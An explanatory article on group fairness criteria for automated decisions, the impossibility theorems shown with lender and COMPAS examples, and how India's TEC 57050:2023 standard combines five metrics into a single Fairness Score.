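# Group Fairness Impossibility Theorems and the Single Certified Fairness Score

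## What does it mean to measure fairness between groups?

Group fairness is a family of statistical tests for automated decisions. An auditor takes the people a system has judged, groups them by a protected attribute such as sex, race or caste, and checks whether some rate is the same in every group. The rate might be how often the system approves people or how often it makes mistakes about them. Computer scientists and statisticians have proposed dozens of these tests, and in 2016 and 2017 several researchers proved that a system generally cannot pass all of the best-known ones at once.

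Standards bodies have begun to write group fairness tests into their rules. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of the Department of Telecommunications, has a national standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, TEC 57050:2023. It combines several group measurements into a single Fairness Score.

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". The same test can have four or five names, so it helps to settle on one set of terms early.

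### From a risk score to an outcome

A bank might use a model to decide who gets a loan. The model uses an applicant's credit history and income to produce a risk score, a number that estimates the probability of some outcome, here that the applicant will repay. The bank lends to applicants whose scores are above a decision threshold and rejects those below it. The outcome is known months or years later, when the borrower repays or defaults.

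Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that the same score can lead to very different decisions, and that the harm or benefit to people comes mostly from the decision. Somebody chooses the threshold that turns scores into decisions, usually based on costs. In Google Research's interactive demonstration *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a bank earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $700 on a default. If the threshold is too low, the bank lends to many people who default; if it is too high, it turns away many who would have repaid. A loan makes money on average only if the chance of repayment is above 0.70, because 0.70 × $300 equals 0.30 × $700. A bank with other costs would choose a different threshold, which would change nearly every rate an auditor might compute from its decisions. So a fairness figure based on decisions describes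 a model together with its threshold, and the same model can look better or worse if the threshold changes.

### A lender with two groups

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome, in this case repayment, so the base rates are 0.50 for group A and 0.30 for group B.

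The lender approves 500 people in group A, and 350 of them repay. Everything else about group A follows by subtraction:

| Group A | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 350 (true positives) | 150 (false positives) | 500 |
| Refused | 150 (false negatives) | 350 (true negatives) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Most of the debate about group fairness concerns three fractions from this table:

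- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved people who repay: 350 / 500 = 0.70.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of people who would repay that the lender approves: 350 / 500 = 0.70. The other 0.30 is the false-negative rate.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would not repay that the lender approves anyway: 150 / 500 = 0.30.

PPV and TPR are easy to mix up because they have the same numerator, the number of approved applicants who repay. PPV divides it by the number of people approved, while TPR divides it by the number who would repay if approved. The two are equal here only because the lender happens to approve exactly as many people as would repay. If it lowered the threshold and approved 700 people, of whom 420 repaid, PPV would fall to 0.60 while TPR rose to 0.84.

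The table also contains information that no real lender has, because a lender learns who repays only among the people it approved. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, calls this a selective labels setting. The lender can still calculate PPV, but not TPR or FPR, which both require the "Refused" row.

### What should be equal?

A fairness criterion compares one or more of these fractions across groups. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, reduces the dozens of proposed criteria to essentially three: equal decisions, equal error rates, and equal meaning of a decision or score. In the formulas below, G is a person's group, R the risk score, D the decision (1 for approval) and Y the true outcome (1 for repayment).

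**Equal decisions.** Statistical parity requires the same share of approvals in each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves half of group A, so statistical parity would require it to approve 500 people in group B. Applicants in group B would then have the same average chance of a loan as applicants in group A, but the lender could still choose any members of the group to receive the loans. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but screens applicants carefully in one and carelessly in the other. This satisfies statistical parity, but the carelessly chosen recruits do worse at the job, which gives their group an undeserved bad record.

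Even a lender with perfect foresight would also violate statistical parity, because it would approve 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. Whether that counts against the lender or the criterion depends on why the base rates differ, which the criterion doesn't account for.

Two common measures of the violation are the difference between approval rates, 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, and their ratio, 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The ideal difference is 0 and the ideal ratio is 1. The choice matters because the two measures can give different impressions. If the approval rates were 0.05 and 0.03, the difference would look harmless at 0.02, but the ratio would still look bad at 0.60.

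**Equal error rates.** Equalized odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, requires the same TPR and the same FPR in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

To match group A, the lender would have to approve 210 of the 300 people in group B who would repay and 210 of the 700 who would not. The perfect lender passes this time, since it approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. The criterion appeals to applicants because anyone who would repay has a 70% chance of approval, whichever group they belong to. But when the lender decides, nobody knows who will repay, and a refused applicant cannot tell which of the two rates applied to her.

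Some people require only the first half of the criterion, equal TPR, which is called equal opportunity. They consider wrongly rejecting a good applicant a worse injustice than accepting a bad one. Others doubt that error rates belong in a definition of fairness at all. Long argues that false-positive rates can differ between groups simply because their base rates differ, even when the score is accurate and everyone faces the same threshold. The textbook responds that error rates show who is harmed by a system's mistakes, and that publishing them gives the system's owner a reason to collect better data on the group that fares worse.

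**Equal meaning.** PPV equality requires that an approval be equally reliable in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

If the lender approved 200 people in group B, 140 of them would have to repay. Calibration makes a similar demand of the risk score, and makes it at every value r that the score can take:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r

In each group, then, 80 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.80 repay. A loan officer therefore has no statistical reason to treat an applicant's score or approval as worth less because of her group. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) warn in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that when this condition fails, decision-makers may come to take predictions less seriously for one of the groups.

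PPV equality and calibration are related, but a system can have one without the other. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, every approved applicant in group A has a score of 0.90, and every approved applicant in group B has a score of 0.60. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, PPV is 0.90 in group A and 0.60 in group B. A calibrated score of 0.80 describes the people who share that score collectively, not any one of them.

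Calibration is also the criterion that developers are most likely to meet without trying. In an experiment from the textbook, a standard model trained to predict income from US census data was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, although no steps had been taken to make it fair. Calibration is therefore weak evidence that anyone worked on fairness.

A lender can meet any one of these group criteria while treating two nearly identical applicants differently. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people get similar treatment. To test for it, someone must first decide what makes two people similar.

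### A "positive" is sometimes bad news

In the lending example, a positive decision is an approval, and a false positive is a person who gets a loan and does not repay it. Defaulting is bad for the applicant, but she does at least get the money she asked for.

In crime prediction, by contrast, "positive" means a prediction of failure, such as rearrest. Berk and colleagues construct an example of 1,000 women on parole, half of whom will not be rearrested. The algorithm wrongly predicts failure for 200 of those 500 women, a false-positive rate of 0.40. If a parole board relies on the prediction, each of the 200 may stay in prison unnecessarily.

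Long uses an example to show that false-positive rates alone cannot settle who gains from an error. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. That gap is a serious grievance when a high rating leads to jail. Long then imagines that officials used the same ratings to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. The false-positive rates would not change, but the mistakes would now favour black defendants.

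Even within lending, the meaning of "positive" varies. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a study of credit scores, counts a correctly identified non-defaulter as a true positive, as the lender here does. In models of loan default, the positive class is commonly default instead.

Swapping the labels does not affect whether statistical parity or equalized odds holds. Error rates that are equal across groups, for instance, stay equal under their new names. PPV equality does change. With default as the positive class, it compares the share of refused applicants in each group who would have defaulted, and approved applicants no longer count. Group A's three fractions would stay the same after a swap, but only because its table happens to be symmetrical. An auditor who receives a column headed "FPR" needs to know which outcome counts as positive before interpreting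 it.

### Audits and certificates

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards, regulations or ethical guidelines set in advance. ProPublica's study of COMPAS is a familiar example. An audit does not have to produce a pass or a fail, or be about statistics.

Certification has a narrower meaning. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The certificate's value comes from that independence. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. *Conformity assessment* (2020), which ISO published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a company's statement about its own product as a declaration. Only a third party, with no stake as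 either provider or user, can certify the product.

ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft, lists "bias and fairness" among the properties of an AI system that a certification body might certify, along with accuracy, security and some twenty others. According to a drafting note, an assessor can assess conformity with a property only if it can be described as specified requirements that the assessor can check. This condition is demanding for fairness, because somebody has to choose the protected attributes and the criterion, and then set a pass mark, the value that a system must reach to be rated fair.

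A certificate based on a poorly chosen fairness measure can be worse than no certificate. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of the gap between auditing standards and practice, uses the term "audit washing" for audits that give a system credibility it does not deserve. It cites audits of hiring software under a New York City law, which can meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely.

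The case for a single score is practical. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022) proposed a Fairness Score and a Fairness Certificate, which a designated third-party auditor would issue after following a fixed procedure. The score and certificate were expected to reduce ambiguity, allow comparison between systems and give buyers confidence in what they deploy. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), the TEC standard could also support certification because it contains a checklist of bias risks, step-by-step tests and a report template.

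The case against a single score is that fairness criteria embody different ideas of what people owe one another. Narayanan (2018) argues in *21 fairness definitions and their politics* that searching for one true definition is not fruitful, because technical considerations cannot settle moral disagreements. Statistical parity, equalized odds and PPV equality each address a different complaint that a refused applicant might bring, and they conflict when the lender's two groups have base rates of 0.50 and 0.30. A buyer who sees only one number and a pass mark on a certificate cannot tell which criteria went into it or which group did worse on them.

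## Why can the main fairness criteria not all be met at once?

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, was biased against black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high rating was equally reliable for black and white defendants. Both sides were analyzing the same people, and both had their arithmetic right. Within the year, researchers proved that no tool could have met both sides' standards of fairness unless it predicted perfectly or the two groups had the same base rate of rearrest.

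### The dispute over COMPAS

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained two years of COMPAS scores from the Broward County sheriff's office and matched them to public criminal records. The scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a higher-risk rating, called a "positive" here, and any new arrest within two years as reoffending.

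| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| FPR: rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 0.449 | 0.235 |
| False-negative rate: rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| PPV: share who reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 0.63 | 0.59 |

ProPublica based its complaint on the two error rates. Besides the gap in false-positive rates, it found that white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than black ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias, relying on PPV, which was about the same for both races. Anthony Flores and two co-authors defended the tool on the related ground of calibration, since defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever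 their race.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tested the full range of cutoffs on the same data and found that the error rates were unequal at all of them, while PPV was roughly equal at cutoffs of 4 or higher. The unequal error rates were therefore not due to the reporters' choice of cutoff, which some critics thought was too low because they believed only scores above 7 should count. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a data processing mistake that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had barely affected the error rates.

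According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of a fair test and shown that they could not all hold at once.

### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the result for scores rather than decisions. They imagine a procedure that sorts people into bins by their known characteristics and gives everyone in a bin the same score. They also assume that, for any set of characteristics, the exact share of people who will have the outcome is known. This generous assumption means that poor data or a badly trained model cannot explain the conflict.

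For the lender with groups A and B, their three conditions are:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, the share of people in a bin who repay equals the bin's score.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Applicants who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** Applicants who would repay have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores. If the only possible scores were 0 and 1, the average score of people who would not repay would be the FPR, and the average score of people who would repay would be the TPR.

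To start the proof, suppose a bin contains 100 people from group A, each with a score of 0.80. Their scores add up to 80, and calibration requires that 80 of them repay. The same match holds in every other bin, so the total of all the scores in a group must equal the number of people in it who would repay, which is 500 in group A and 300 in group B. The lender can spread the scores out or bunch them together, but it can't change the total.

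The same total can be split by outcome. Let N be the number of people in a group and μ the number who would repay. Let x be the average score of those who would not repay, and y the average score of those who would. Then

(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by N, and writing p for the base rate μ/N, gives

(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of repayment. It is 1 in group A (0.50 / 0.50) and 3/7 in group B (0.30 / 0.70), so calibration requires

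x = 1 − y in group A, and x = (3/7)(1 − y) in group B.

The two balance conditions now require x and y to be the same in both groups, so 1 − y must equal three sevenths of itself. This is possible only if 1 − y is 0, so y is 1 and x is 0. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, these averages require every repayer to score 1 and everyone else to score 0, which means the lender predicts repayment perfectly.

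If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and any pair of averages on that line would satisfy both. The criteria can therefore all be met at once only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

Suppose the lender's score is calibrated and repayers in both groups average 0.60. Applicants who would not repay then average 0.40 in group A and 0.17 in group B. If the score improves until repayers in both groups average 0.90, those averages fall to 0.10 and 0.04. Better prediction narrows the gap between the groups, which is a good reason to want it, but some gap remains unless prediction is perfect.

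Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't ensure that any particular score meets them. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets all three, but a lender couldn't use that score to distinguish between applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most accurate score is calibrated but may be unbalanced, in which case any score that meets all three conditions is less accurate.

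The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software, and it holds even without a history of prejudice. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must then have at least one of three defects: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, non-carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

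Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, since nobody expects exact equality in practice. If a score meets all three conditions to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or the average score of the positive class is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. The function is

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

and it shrinks to zero as ε does. For a tolerance of 1% it is about 0.105. The lender's base rates differ by 0.20, so it could meet the conditions to within 1% only if repayers in both groups had an average score of at least 0.895. At a tolerance of 5% the function is about 0.32 and the theorem no longer restricts this lender, although that may only mean that the bound is loose. How much a tolerance helps a real system is a separate question.

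### The same conflict in decisions

Loan officers, auditors and judges usually see decisions. Chouldechova derived an equation for decisions that connects the base rate, PPV, TPR and FPR.

It takes a few lines of counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, the number of approved people who repay is TPR × p × N, and the number of approved people who default is FPR × (1 − p) × N. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among the approved is therefore [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]. But a share PPV of approved people repay and a share 1 − PPV do not, so the same ratio is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

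FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, proves the equation relating FPR, TPR, PPV and the odds p / (1 − p) by using Bayes' rule to reduce both sides to the same fraction. The equation is therefore an identity that holds for every decision rule that approves at least one eventual repayer. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different odds, their FPRs must also differ, unless PPV is 1, which makes both FPRs zero.

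The COMPAS figures fit this formula. For black defendants the three factors are 1.06, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to an FPR of 0.449. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which give 0.235. If COMPAS had matched its PPV and TPR for white defendants to those for black defendants, the white FPR would have been 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or about 0.275, still far below 0.449. So even if Northpointe had equalized PPV, its own measure of fairness, and caught the same share of reoffenders in each group, ProPublica would still have found a higher FPR for black defendants.

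The lender faces the same choice. In group A, its PPV and TPR are both 0.70 and its FPR is 0.30. In group B, it can use classifier P, which matches group A's PPV and TPR, or classifier E, which matches group A's TPR and FPR.

| | Group A, either classifier | Group B, classifier P | Group B, classifier E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Approved and repay | 350 | 210 | 210 |
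| Approved and default | 150 | 90 | 210 |
| Share approved | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.129 | 0.30 |
| PPV | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With classifier P, approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, and applicants who would repay have a 70% chance of getting a loan in either group. But 30% of people who would default get a loan in group A, compared with about 13% in group B. Classifier E removes that difference by approving 120 more people in group B, all of whom default, so half of its loans to the group go bad. If the lender again earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, it breaks even in group B with classifier P and loses $84,000 there with classifier E. The extra loans may also harm the 120 people who default on them.

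P is probably the better system for this lender, but that could change if the numbers were different or if a false positive meant a night in jail rather than a loan.

Berk and colleagues show that a difference in failure rates alone can produce the conflict. They start with hypothetical women on parole, for whom the algorithm is wrong about 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. For men, they double the number who fail and change nothing else, so the error rates stay at 40%. But among those predicted to succeed, 57% of men fail, compared with 40% of women. Berk and colleagues then adjust the algorithm for men until a prediction of success is wrong 40% of the time for both sexes. The share of failures it misses then falls from 40% to 20% for men but stays at 40% for women.

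### What the theorems do not rule out

Calibration and equal false-positive rates do not contradict each other, although these results are sometimes shortened to suggest that they do. The conflict arises only when both error rates must be equal across groups, along with calibration or equal PPV.

Chouldechova's equation shows this, because it allows one rate to differ between groups when the other two are equal. Suppose the lender wants PPV to be 0.70 and FPR to be 0.129 in both groups. Group B already has those figures under classifier P, with a TPR of 0.70. In group A, where the odds of repayment are 1, the equation gives a TPR of 0.30. The lender could reach that rate by lending to a random three in seven of the 500 people it would otherwise approve in group A. Both criteria would then hold exactly. However, applicants in group A who would repay would have a 30% chance of a loan, compared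 with 70% in group B, and nobody in group B would be better off.

A calibrated score can also meet one balance condition but not the other. For example, the average score of people who would not repay can be 0.20 in both groups if repayers average 0.80 in group A and 0.53 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for scores like this when one kind of error does much more damage than the other.

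Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply the criteria to different objects. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, cite a 2021 result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that, under specified conditions, a score can be calibrated while the decisions made with it have equal error rates. The decisions will still have unequal PPV, as classifier E does. So an auditor could truthfully report that a lender's score is calibrated and the lender's decisions satisfy equalized odds, and a reader who remembered only the shortened theorem would think the report was mistaken.

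### Statistical parity conflicts as well

Statistical parity was not at issue in the COMPAS dispute, and Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify in predicting crime. It matters more in lending and hiring, but it too generally cannot be met together with the other criteria.

A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For classifier E that is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, which matches the gap between 0.50 and 0.42 in the table. If the base rates differ, this gap closes only when TPR equals FPR. The lender would then approve people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, so its decisions would contain no information about repayment.

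Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an example of a system that satisfies both criteria even though the groups' base rates differ. A bank screens 8,000 mortgage applications, 6,000 from experienced workers with a base rate of 0.33 and 2,000 from young workers with a base rate of 0.10. It shortlists 30% of the good applicants and 30% of the bad ones in each group. Both criteria hold exactly, but the bank selects no better than it would by drawing lots. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal frameworks rely on statistical parity because it needs no record of true outcomes. They recommend checking whether base rates differ before enforcing statistical parity.

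Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration. The average of a calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate, so it must be 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B. The scores therefore cannot have the same distribution in both groups, as statistical parity requires.

Equal PPV is a weaker requirement, and it is compatible with statistical parity. The lender could approve 300 people in each group, with 210 repaying in each. But of the 700 people refused in each group, 290 in group A would have repaid and only 90 in group B, so a refusal would indicate a different chance of repayment in each group. This is one reason to be careful with the word "calibration" when it describes decisions. Liang's definition covers both approvals and refusals, while equal PPV covers only approvals.

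Smola and Smola bring these results together in one theorem. They define three broad notions of fairness for a score. Independence, which corresponds to statistical parity, requires the same distribution of scores in each group. Separation, which corresponds to equalized odds, requires the same distribution among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency requires that any given score go with the same rate of the outcome in each group, whatever that rate is. Sufficiency is looser than calibration, and it suits COMPAS, whose scores of 1 to 10 are not probabilities. When base rates differ:

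- independence and separation can hold together only if the score carries no information about the outcome;
- separation and sufficiency can hold together only if prediction is perfect;
- independence and sufficiency cannot hold together at all.

The conflict between independence and separation can also be quantified. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR is always at least the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR in either group. For a lender with a base-rate gap of 0.20, and a TPR of 0.70 and FPR of 0.30 in one group, the sum must be at least 0.08. Classifier E's sum is exactly 0.08. Classifier P has an approval gap of 0.20 and an FPR gap of 0.17, so its sum is 0.37. The sum does not include PPV, so it does not reflect the fact that half of classifier E's loans to group B go bad.

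### What the proofs assume

The theorems take each person's outcome as given. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about where the outcomes came from, so their result holds for any set of labels, including inaccurate ones. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the base rates in the arrest records will differ and the criteria will conflict, even if the groups behave the same. The proofs can't establish whether recorded base rates are accurate, which requires separate evidence.

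The impossibility theorems also treat the base rates as fixed, an assumption that Penn and Patty drop. In their model, people choose how to behave based partly on the consequences of each possible classification. An institution can therefore change the base rates by changing the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit. In Penn and Patty's two-stage procedure, the institution first adds randomness to its decisions until TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. It then adjusts the stakes separately for each group until people in both comply at the same rate. Once the base rates match, PPV matches too, and the criteria no longer conflict.

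The conflict comes back in another form, because people who receive the same decision may now face different consequences depending on their group, such as a larger fine or a smaller reward. Penn and Patty add equal stakes and a condition on incentives to the list of criteria, and prove that these cannot always be met together with equal error rates and equal PPV, though in many circumstances they can. They point out that income-scaled fines already attach different consequences to the same finding. The approach depends on people being able to choose the outcome. It might work for filing a tax return on time, but it would do much less for a borrower who defaults because she has lost her job.

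### Equal base rates do not make a checklist sufficient

Smola and Smola argue that passing every test on an auditor's list would not certify a system as fair, even if the base rates matched. They call this result the Pokémon theorem because there is always another criterion to catch.

Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups. For statistical parity, the quantity is 1 for an approved person and 0 for a refused one. Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds when the arrow has no component in its direction. A finite list of criteria covers finitely many directions, so an arrow with nonzero length can be at right angles to all of them. In that case, the proof constructs another criterion that fails, which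 measures the difference along the arrow itself.

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem defines "unfair" very broadly. Any difference between the groups' data counts, so two groups with different average ages would violate some criterion, though few people would complain to a regulator about that. Smola and Smola accept that a finite list can certify a limited family of criteria. In their experiment on the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two criteria was too small to measure. The theorem is a serious objection to a certificate that declares a system fair without qualification, but a much weaker one to a certificate that names the tests the system passed.

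### No criterion wins

None of these proofs shows which criterion should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation about how to handle the conflict. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Penn and Patty observe that equal error rates will often benefit one group while equal PPV benefits the other, and that statistics cannot show whose interests should come first.

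Chouldechova shows how to work out who is harmed by a given choice. She imagines a court that gives every defendant rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants is then the gap between the maximum and the minimum, multiplied by the difference between the groups' false-positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a gap of twelve months, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts. This could happen even if the tool's high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both races.

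## How does India's national standard produce a single Fairness Score?

Under TEC's standard, an auditor measures several fairness criteria, works out how far the system is from the ideal value on each, and combines the distances into one number.

Avinash Agarwal, a TEC official, and two co-authors proposed this score in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, dated 19 January 2022, a month before TEC opened its first public consultation on the subject. Agarwal has since co-written papers on the finished standard and on software that applies it. The description of the method here relies on those papers rather than the standard's text, so it comes largely from someone with a stake in the method.

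### From consultation to standard

The consultation to develop a voluntary fairness assessment opened on 22 February 2022 and was due to close two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. A notice reposted in Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems* gave public trust as the reason and noted that government bodies were already using AI to deliver public services.

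TEC issued a draft on 29 December 2022 and the final standard, TEC 57050:2023, on 7 July 2023. To help put the standard into practice, it signed an agreement with the technology institute IIIT-Delhi on 3 November 2023, according to Communications Today's *TEC and IIIT Delhi collaborate to drive trustworthy AI innovation*, and later one with Amrita University. OpenGov Asia reports that both partnerships were meant to produce tools for assessing bias risk and a framework for certification.

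Publication by TEC does not by itself make the standard mandatory. Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time*, a short news summary, described the fairness ratings as not yet mandatory for online platforms. However, the draft raised the possibility that regulators in some sectors would require companies to obtain a certificate.

### Three steps

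*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) sets out the three steps of an assessment as follows.

The assessor answers a detailed bias-risk questionnaire about where bias could enter the system, and the answers place the system in a high, medium or low risk category. The category helps determine how much test data the assessor needs, how varied the data should be and how much disparity is acceptable.

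The software tool Nishpaksh provides examples of the questions. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) divides them into seven areas: the data, the model, the software pipeline, the user interface, deployment, human oversight and the system as a whole. For the data, an assessor considers whether the records carry over past discrimination and whether annotators labelled every group consistently. For deployment, one question is whether the people the system now judges differ from those in its training data. Each area gets a rating from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high).

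These ratings partly reflect how carefully a team built the system. A team that follows standard methods without thinking about bias gets a medium rating, and a team that reduces bias at every stage gets a very low one. The ratings help in deciding how thoroughly to test, but they can't replace testing, because a careful team can still produce a model with a large gap in error rates.

The assessor then picks fairness metrics that suit the use and decides how far each may differ from its ideal value. In Nishpaksh, users first record the model's type, purpose and sector. A hospital and a recruiter may therefore end up with different metrics and limits.

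**Bias tests.** Finally, the assessor runs the system under various scenarios and compares its outcomes across attributes such as race, sex and age. Agarwal and colleagues describe tests both before and after deployment. Nishpaksh recalculates the metrics on many random resamples of the test data to give a 95% confidence interval for each metric. This improves on the 2022 procedure, which produced only point estimates.

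### The five metrics

The formula for the score comes from *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. Its twelve-step procedure begins with a list of the protected attributes. For each attribute, the auditor decides which group is privileged and which is unprivileged, and sets a tolerance band, the range around the ideal value within which a metric is acceptable.

The auditor calculates two of the five metrics from the labels in the training data and the other three from the trained system's predictions on separate test data. For example, Agarwal and the two co-authors used the German Credit dataset, a standard research dataset that labels each person a good or bad credit risk. They trained a model on 85% of the records and tested it on the rest, with sex as the only protected attribute and men as the privileged group.

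| Metric | Calculation | Value | Ideal | Squared distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Share of women with a positive label, minus the share of men | −0.0854 | 0 | 0.0073 |
| Disparate impact ratio | Share of women with a positive label, divided by the share of men | 0.8816 | 1 | 0.0140 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR for men minus TPR for women | 0.0679 | 0 | 0.0046 |
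| Equal mis-opportunity difference | FPR for men minus FPR for women | 0.1333 | 0 | 0.0178 |
| Average odds difference | Half the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps, with the sign reversed | −0.1006 | 0 | 0.0101 |

The first two rows measure statistical parity in the recorded outcomes the system learned from, although the term usually refers to a system's decisions. In this dataset, about 72% of the men and 64% of the women have a positive label. Every model trained on the same records would get the same values in these two rows, however good or bad it was.

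The five metrics also overlap, and together they describe only three gaps, in labels, TPR and FPR. The first two are different summaries of the gap in labels, and the fifth is calculated entirely from the third and fourth. The fifth keeps the signs of the gaps, so a TPR gap in favour of one group and an FPR gap in favour of the other partly cancel.

The score includes neither PPV nor calibration. In the COMPAS dispute, it would have reflected the error-rate differences ProPublica complained about, but not the similar PPVs Northpointe cited in its defence. An auditor may substitute "any other metric considered appropriate", which could include PPV, but the procedure does not require it.

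### From five metrics to one score

The auditor first calculates a Bias Index for each protected attribute. If there are n metrics, M_ij is the value of metric j for attribute i, and M′_j is that metric's ideal value, then

BI_i = √[ Σ_j (M_ij − M′_j)² / n ]

This is a root mean square. Squaring removes the signs, so a gap in favour of women counts the same as an equal gap in favour of men. It also gives one large gap more weight than several small ones that add up to the same total. In the German Credit example, the squared distances sum to 0.0538. Dividing by 5 gives 0.01076, and the square root is 0.1037, the value in the paper's table.

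The Fairness Score combines the indexes of all m protected attributes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1:

FS = 1 − √[ Σ_i BI_i² / m ]

With only one attribute, the score is 1 minus the index, which is 0.8963 for German Credit. For a model trained on US census data, the three indexes were 0.19 for race, 0.31 for sex and 0.49 for marital status. Their root mean square is 0.35, so the score is 0.65.

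A perfect system has an index of 0 for every attribute and a score of 1. Lower scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.65 means that the typical distance from the ideal, across all metrics and attributes, was 0.35, not that the system treated 65% of people fairly. That distance combines differences between rates with ratios of rates.

### Where is the pass mark?

*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* suggests treating a Bias Index from 0 to 0.1 as unbiased and a Fairness Score from 0.9 to 1 as fair. German Credit falls just outside both ranges.

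The paper starts its argument for these limits with the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US guideline that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The paper takes this as a tolerance of 20%, adopts a band of plus or minus 10%, and applies 0.1 to the index. It does not derive the last step, and the four-fifths rule concerns a single ratio, while the index averages five metrics.

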